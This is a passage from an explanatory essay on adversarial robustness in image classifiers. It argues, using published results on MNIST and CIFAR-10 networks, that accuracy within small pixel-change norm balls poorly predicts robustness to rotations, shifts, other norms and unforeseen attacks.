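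The group also suggested using some families of changes only for testing, not for training. They didn't think this would stop an intelligent attacker, because random changes usually do less harm than chosen ones, but they considered the measurement more reliable than robust accuracy in the ball.

The minimum-requirement argument can therefore justify including the norm ball among the tests, but not preferring it to rotations or random scribbles.

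### A better ball score with a worse result

Suppose two classifiers face an attacker who can either make small pixel changes or rotate the image.

| Classifier | Accuracy in the ball | Accuracy under rotation | Highest possible accuracy against an attacker who can do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 45% | 45% |

The attacker can use either rotation or small changes on each image, whichever works, so a classifier withstands the attack only on images that survive both. That is at most 20% of images for A and 45% for B. The true figures are lower if some of the images that survive the more effective method do not survive the other.

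In that case, replacing B with A raises accuracy in the ball by 20 points and lowers accuracy against this attacker by 25. Both classifiers satisfy the inequality, since A's accuracy is 20% against the attacker and 70% in the ball, and B's is 45% and 50%. The inequality only prevents accuracy against the stronger attacker from exceeding accuracy in the ball, so raising one need not raise the other.

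Further work on small changes alone would not help B much either. Even if B withstood every change in the ball on every image, rotations would still limit it to 45%. Improving robustness in the ball is essential only when failures there limit the classifier.

To test whether real networks behave like A and B, researchers have trained networks on perturbations in the ball and then attacked them in other ways.

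### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), including Mądry, tested networks against an attacker who could rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by about a tenth of its width. The adversarially trained networks resembled those in Mądry's 2017 paper. For each image, the group tried 775 combinations of angle and shift and counted the image as safe only if the network classified all of them correctly.

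| Network | Unaltered | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, trained in the ℓ∞ ball | 98.65% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, trained in the ℓ∞ ball | 80.21% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, training in the ball made the network much easier to fool. Shifts caused the difference, because the two networks did about equally well against rotation alone. On CIFAR-10, the network trained in the ball did slightly better against combinations but worse against shifts alone and rotations alone. It was also 12 points less accurate on unaltered photographs, which accounts for some of the loss. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent.

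The altered digits were still recognizable. An MNIST network that the group trained on rotated and shifted digits was 97.32% accurate against the worst combination of rotation and shift. Shifting a photograph can push part of the object out of the frame, so the group repeated the CIFAR-10 test on images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole object in view. An ordinary network trained on such images was still only 6.55% accurate.

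These failures matter even without an attacker, because objects in real photographs are often tilted or off-centre. A single random rotation and shift lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.62% to 60.93%.

### Which methods carry over

Researchers might still learn something general from studying robustness in a small ball if their methods also work for other kinds of perturbation. This is partly why Mangal and colleagues call ℓp robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness. For example, researchers can limit the angle of a rotation just as they limit pixel changes.

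Engstrom and colleagues found that some of the methods carried over to rotations and shifts, but an important one, projected gradient descent, did not. It works well inside the ball, where Mądry and colleagues had found that separate searches end at peaks of similar height. With rotations and shifts, the attacker controls only three numbers, the angle and the shift in each of two directions, but the loss has many low peaks where the search gets stuck. After 200 steps of gradient search, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still had an accuracy of 62.69%, so a researcher who relied on that search would have thought it fairly robust. Trying ten random combinations of angle and shift for each image lowered the accuracy to 20.13%, and trying all 775 lowered it to 2.80%.

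The min-max formula did carry over, because its set of allowed changes can consist of rotations and shifts. Trying all 775 combinations at every training step would have taken too long, so the group tried ten at random and trained on the worst. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against the worst combination from 2.80% to 69.17%. Training on a somewhat wider range of changes and taking a vote over the network's predictions for several random versions of each input raised it to about 82%. These gains came from training against rotations and shifts, using the idea of worst-case training from research on the ball.

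### Networks trained for one norm

Changing the norm can also expose a network's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks against different attacks and tested them on 1,000 images. Their ℓ∞ budget was 4/255, half the usual size. Their ℓ1 budget allowed a total change of 2,000 brightness levels, enough to move 20 colour values by 100 levels each.

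The network trained against ℓ∞ changes had an accuracy of 71.0% in the ℓ∞ ball. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose ℓ∞ or ℓ1 for each image, and to 8.7% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ changes and rotations with shifts. The network trained against ℓ1 changes had an accuracy of only 53.4% in the ℓ∞ ball, but its accuracy was still 53.1% when the attacker could choose either norm. These two networks are a real example of classifiers A and B, since the one with the lower accuracy in the ball was more than three times as accurate when the attacker could choose the norm.

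The ℓ1-trained network, however, couldn't do noticeably better against the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks together without improving in the ℓ∞ ball, because almost every image that survived the ℓ∞ attack also survived the ℓ1 attack.

In the experiment, training against one norm also gave some robustness to the other, but the benefit depended heavily on which norm was used in training. Under ℓ1 changes, an ordinary network had 0% accuracy, while the ℓ∞-trained network had at least 16.4%, the share of images it classified correctly under both attacks. Training against ℓ1 changes raised accuracy in the ℓ∞ ball from 0% to 53.4%.

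*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports a similar imbalance and suggests that training against ℓ2 changes may be better than the more common ℓ∞ training. It also finds that robustness to one kind of change sometimes hurts robustness to another, as in networks trained against elastic deformation, which warps the image. The paper recommends testing each kind of change at many sizes, because a comparison at one size can make transfer look better or worse than it is.

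### A trick that works only in the ball

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found out how a network had become robust in the ℓ∞ ball without becoming robust elsewhere. They trained it at ε = 0.3 and looked at its first layer. The layer had learned filters that work roughly like

$$z = \max\bigl(0,\; \alpha\,(x - 0.3)\bigr)$$

where x is a pixel value and α a positive constant. Most MNIST pixels are blank, with a value of 0. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise a blank pixel to 0.3 at most, so z stays at 0 and the later layers never receive his change.

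An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2 can instead raise 16 blank pixels to 0.5, since √(16 × 0.5²) = 2. Each of these pixels is above the threshold, so the change gets through. When the attacker could choose among the ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls, the network withstood the attack on only 6.8% of digits.

The thresholds also made gradient-based tests misleading. Raising a pixel slightly has no effect on z while the pixel stays below 0.3, so an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker following the gradient has no reason to raise it further. The network therefore looked robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes when tested with projected gradient descent, but attacks that don't use gradients broke it.

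Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks against all three norms at once. These networks also learned the thresholds, and they were only about 50% accurate against an attacker who could choose among the norms. Networks trained against a single norm had withstood attacks in that norm well, so MNIST was further from solved than it had seemed from scores in the ℓ∞ ball.

### Whether one network can resist every attack

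Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in one simple problem no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, the strong feature might equal the class 95% of the time, while each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.03 times the class, with a standard deviation of 1. For class +1, the weak features then add up to 300 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their total is right 99.9% of the time.

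An ℓ∞ attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can move that total from 300 to −300 but can't turn a strong feature of +1 into −1. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but can barely change the total. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists only the ℓ∞ attacker, and one that relies on the total resists only the ℓ1 attacker.

Combining the features doesn't help. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker lowers every weak feature of class +1 inputs by 0.06. The strong feature is still usually +1, and the weak features now average −0.03. Suppose the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature of class −1 inputs. The strong feature is now usually +1, and the weak features still average −0.03. The two attacks have turned opposite classes into inputs with exactly the same distribution. Any answer a classifier gives is wrong for one of the two classes, so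 its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, which is the error of a classifier that always answers "+1".

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts, but cautioned that such problems are much simpler than real data. The same obstacle may not exist for photographs. In the proof, the altered inputs of the two classes have the same distribution, so a person couldn't tell them apart either. But people can usually recognize a cat both under faint noise and in a tilted photograph, so a classifier that withstands both is possible in principle, even if current training methods don't find it.

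In practice, the pair could train one CIFAR-10 network to resist two attacks fairly well by using, at each training step, whichever attack did more harm to the image. Accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations, and 65.7% when the choice was between ℓ∞ perturbations and rotations with shifts. Both figures are about 5 points below what separ
ate networks would allow if there were no trade-off between resisting one attack and resisting the other. For most images, these networks withstood either every kind of attack or none, which suggests that some images are easier to classify robustly.

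But this approach requires someone to list the attacks in advance, and the compute needed for training grows in proportion to the number of attacks. It also leaves out mixtures of attacks. When the attacker could combine part of the allowed rotation and shift with part of the allowed noise, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and on MNIST it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

### Attacks that defenders didn't expect

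An attacker can also alter an input in a way that no defense was trained against. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built an ImageNet test for this that included four new attacks. They found that existing defenses gave little robustness to attacks they weren't trained against, and concluded that ℓ∞ tests give a narrow account of robustness.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had tried a much cruder attack on the MNIST network of Mądry's group, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They altered only the background of each digit, meaning every pixel more than two steps away from any pixel with a value above 0.7, and put no limit on how much those pixels could change. The digits remained readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

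In another attack, they drew a line across the digit in a random direction and tried again if the network still answered correctly. The median number of attempts before an error was six. The attacker needed no access to the network's weights, design or training data.

The group found the result of the background attack unsurprising, since Mądry and colleagues had never claimed robustness to such changes. The result still shows how loose the upper limit can be. The network keeps almost 90% accuracy within the ball, but an attacker who can draw on the background reduces it to zero. A larger ball wouldn't solve the problem, because the altered digits were so far from the originals in every ℓp norm that a ball large enough to include them would also contain images of other digits.

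All of these networks date from 2019 or earlier, and leaderboard scores in the ball have risen a great deal since. But *Auto-ART* (2026) tested leaderboard networks and still found a gap in robustness between kinds of attack.

### Benefits outside the ball

Mangal and colleagues cite two papers, from 2019 and 2020, in which better ℓp robustness also led to better robustness against other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues cite four papers on robustness to unseen changes. One of these four papers limits changes to a network's internal activations rather than to pixels, so it only weakly supports training in the pixel ball. Neither group says how large the gains were. The gains could be substantial for related attacks, judging by what Tramèr and Boneh measured between norms, but close to nothing for unrelated ones, judging by the results on rotations.

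Both groups also list advantages that have little to do with attackers. Networks trained for robustness in the ball can be easier to adapt to a new task, and their predictions may be easier to interpret. The training can also help ordinary generalization and stabilize the training of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. Mangal and colleagues add that in studies of camera-guided systems, networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust.

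Robust networks also have drawbacks. Croce and colleagues found that they are significantly underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their predicted probabilities indicate. Someone who uses those probabilities to decide when to trust a network would trust it too rarely.

These side benefits may be a good reason to train in the ball. But they don't support the claim that ball accuracy measures progress against attackers in general, because a network that adapts well to a new task may still fail when somebody draws a line across the picture.

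### The ball as a toy problem

Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant small-norm attacks as a toy problem in their 2014 paper. They wanted evaluation to be easy and hoped that a solution would generalize to other problems. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so the account is first-hand, although it came four years later.

The hope had some basis, because a network might learn to ignore meaningless pixel changes by learning which features of an image matter, and such a network would probably handle rotations and scribbles better too. But a network can also solve the toy problem with a trick that works only on that problem, as the MNIST network did with its thresholds.

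By 2018 Gilmer and colleagues thought that something like this had happened. The best defenses trained directly on what the test measured, and the results didn't seem to generalize to other threat models. They concluded that researchers needed more realistic tests, and that unless researchers know what an attacker can do, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security". That is a fair comment on rising scores but too strong for very low ones, because a model that can be fooled on nearly every image by changes within the ball can't be secure against anyone able to find and make those changes.

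### Goodfellow's agenda of 2019

A year later, Goodfellow described a second gap between the usual tests and real attacks. Machine learning normally assumes that the inputs a model receives after training are independent and come from the same distribution as its training data. An attacker can violate the distribution assumption by altering images, or the independence assumption by repeatedly exploiting one of the model's mistakes. Work on the norm ball doesn't address this repeated exploitation.

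To illustrate his proposal for models that keep changing during use, he described a deliberately simple defense. The model stores every input it receives and abstains if it receives the same input again. An attacker who resubmits an input the model got wrong therefore gains only one error from it, and the attacker's overall error rate can't exceed the model's ordinary error rate.

Goodfellow didn't intend anyone to rely on this defense. Two people may receive the same legitimate email and both want it checked for spam. An attacker could add a little noise to each copy so that no two match, or use his own copy of the model to collect thousands of different mistakes before attacking. The example only shows that a changing model can stop an attack that defeats every fixed model with a nonzero error rate.

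He did not want researchers to abandon adversarial training or certified defenses, which help models cope with altered inputs. He expected an eventual solution to need both kinds of protection, and perhaps also query limits and an option to refuse doubtful inputs. He speculated that security works like a logical "and", so that performance under attack stays near zero if any part is missing.

If he is right, better robustness in the ball could be a real advance yet not measurably improve security until the other parts exist. This makes the minimum-requirement argument more plausible but also harder to test, because someone could make the same excuse for any defense that doesn't seem to help.

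### What the requirement is necessary for

Croce and colleagues call small-norm robustness necessary. For an ideal classifier, this is almost true by definition, because such a classifier gives the right answer after any change that preserves the label, and they rely on perturbation budgets meant to preserve it. For the security of a deployed system, it is true only if attackers can make small-norm changes. Small-norm robustness can also be necessary without being the most urgent problem. If attackers can rotate images, a network with 71% accuracy in the ball and under 10% against rotations has more to gain from work on rotations.

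Mangal and colleagues go further and call the norm-bounded threat model a minimal requirement for the safe use of models in security-critical settings. One of their arguments doesn't depend on what attackers can do. They call a model conceptually sound if it relies on features that people would accept as reasons for its output. In their example, a model that recognizes dogs by the tennis ball beside them isn't conceptually sound, and it labels a cat with a tennis ball "dog". If a meaningless change to a few pixels alters a model's output, the model must be relying on something that no person would accept as a reason.

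On this view, failure inside the norm ball is a defect even in a malware detector or a face-recognition camera whose attackers could never produce the change. The argument requires that no change within the ball alter the correct label. Robustness in the ball doesn't rule out defects. Faint changes to the pixels can't remove a tennis ball from a photograph, so a model that identifies dogs by looking for tennis balls could be perfectly robust in the norm ball and still call a cat with a tennis ball a dog.
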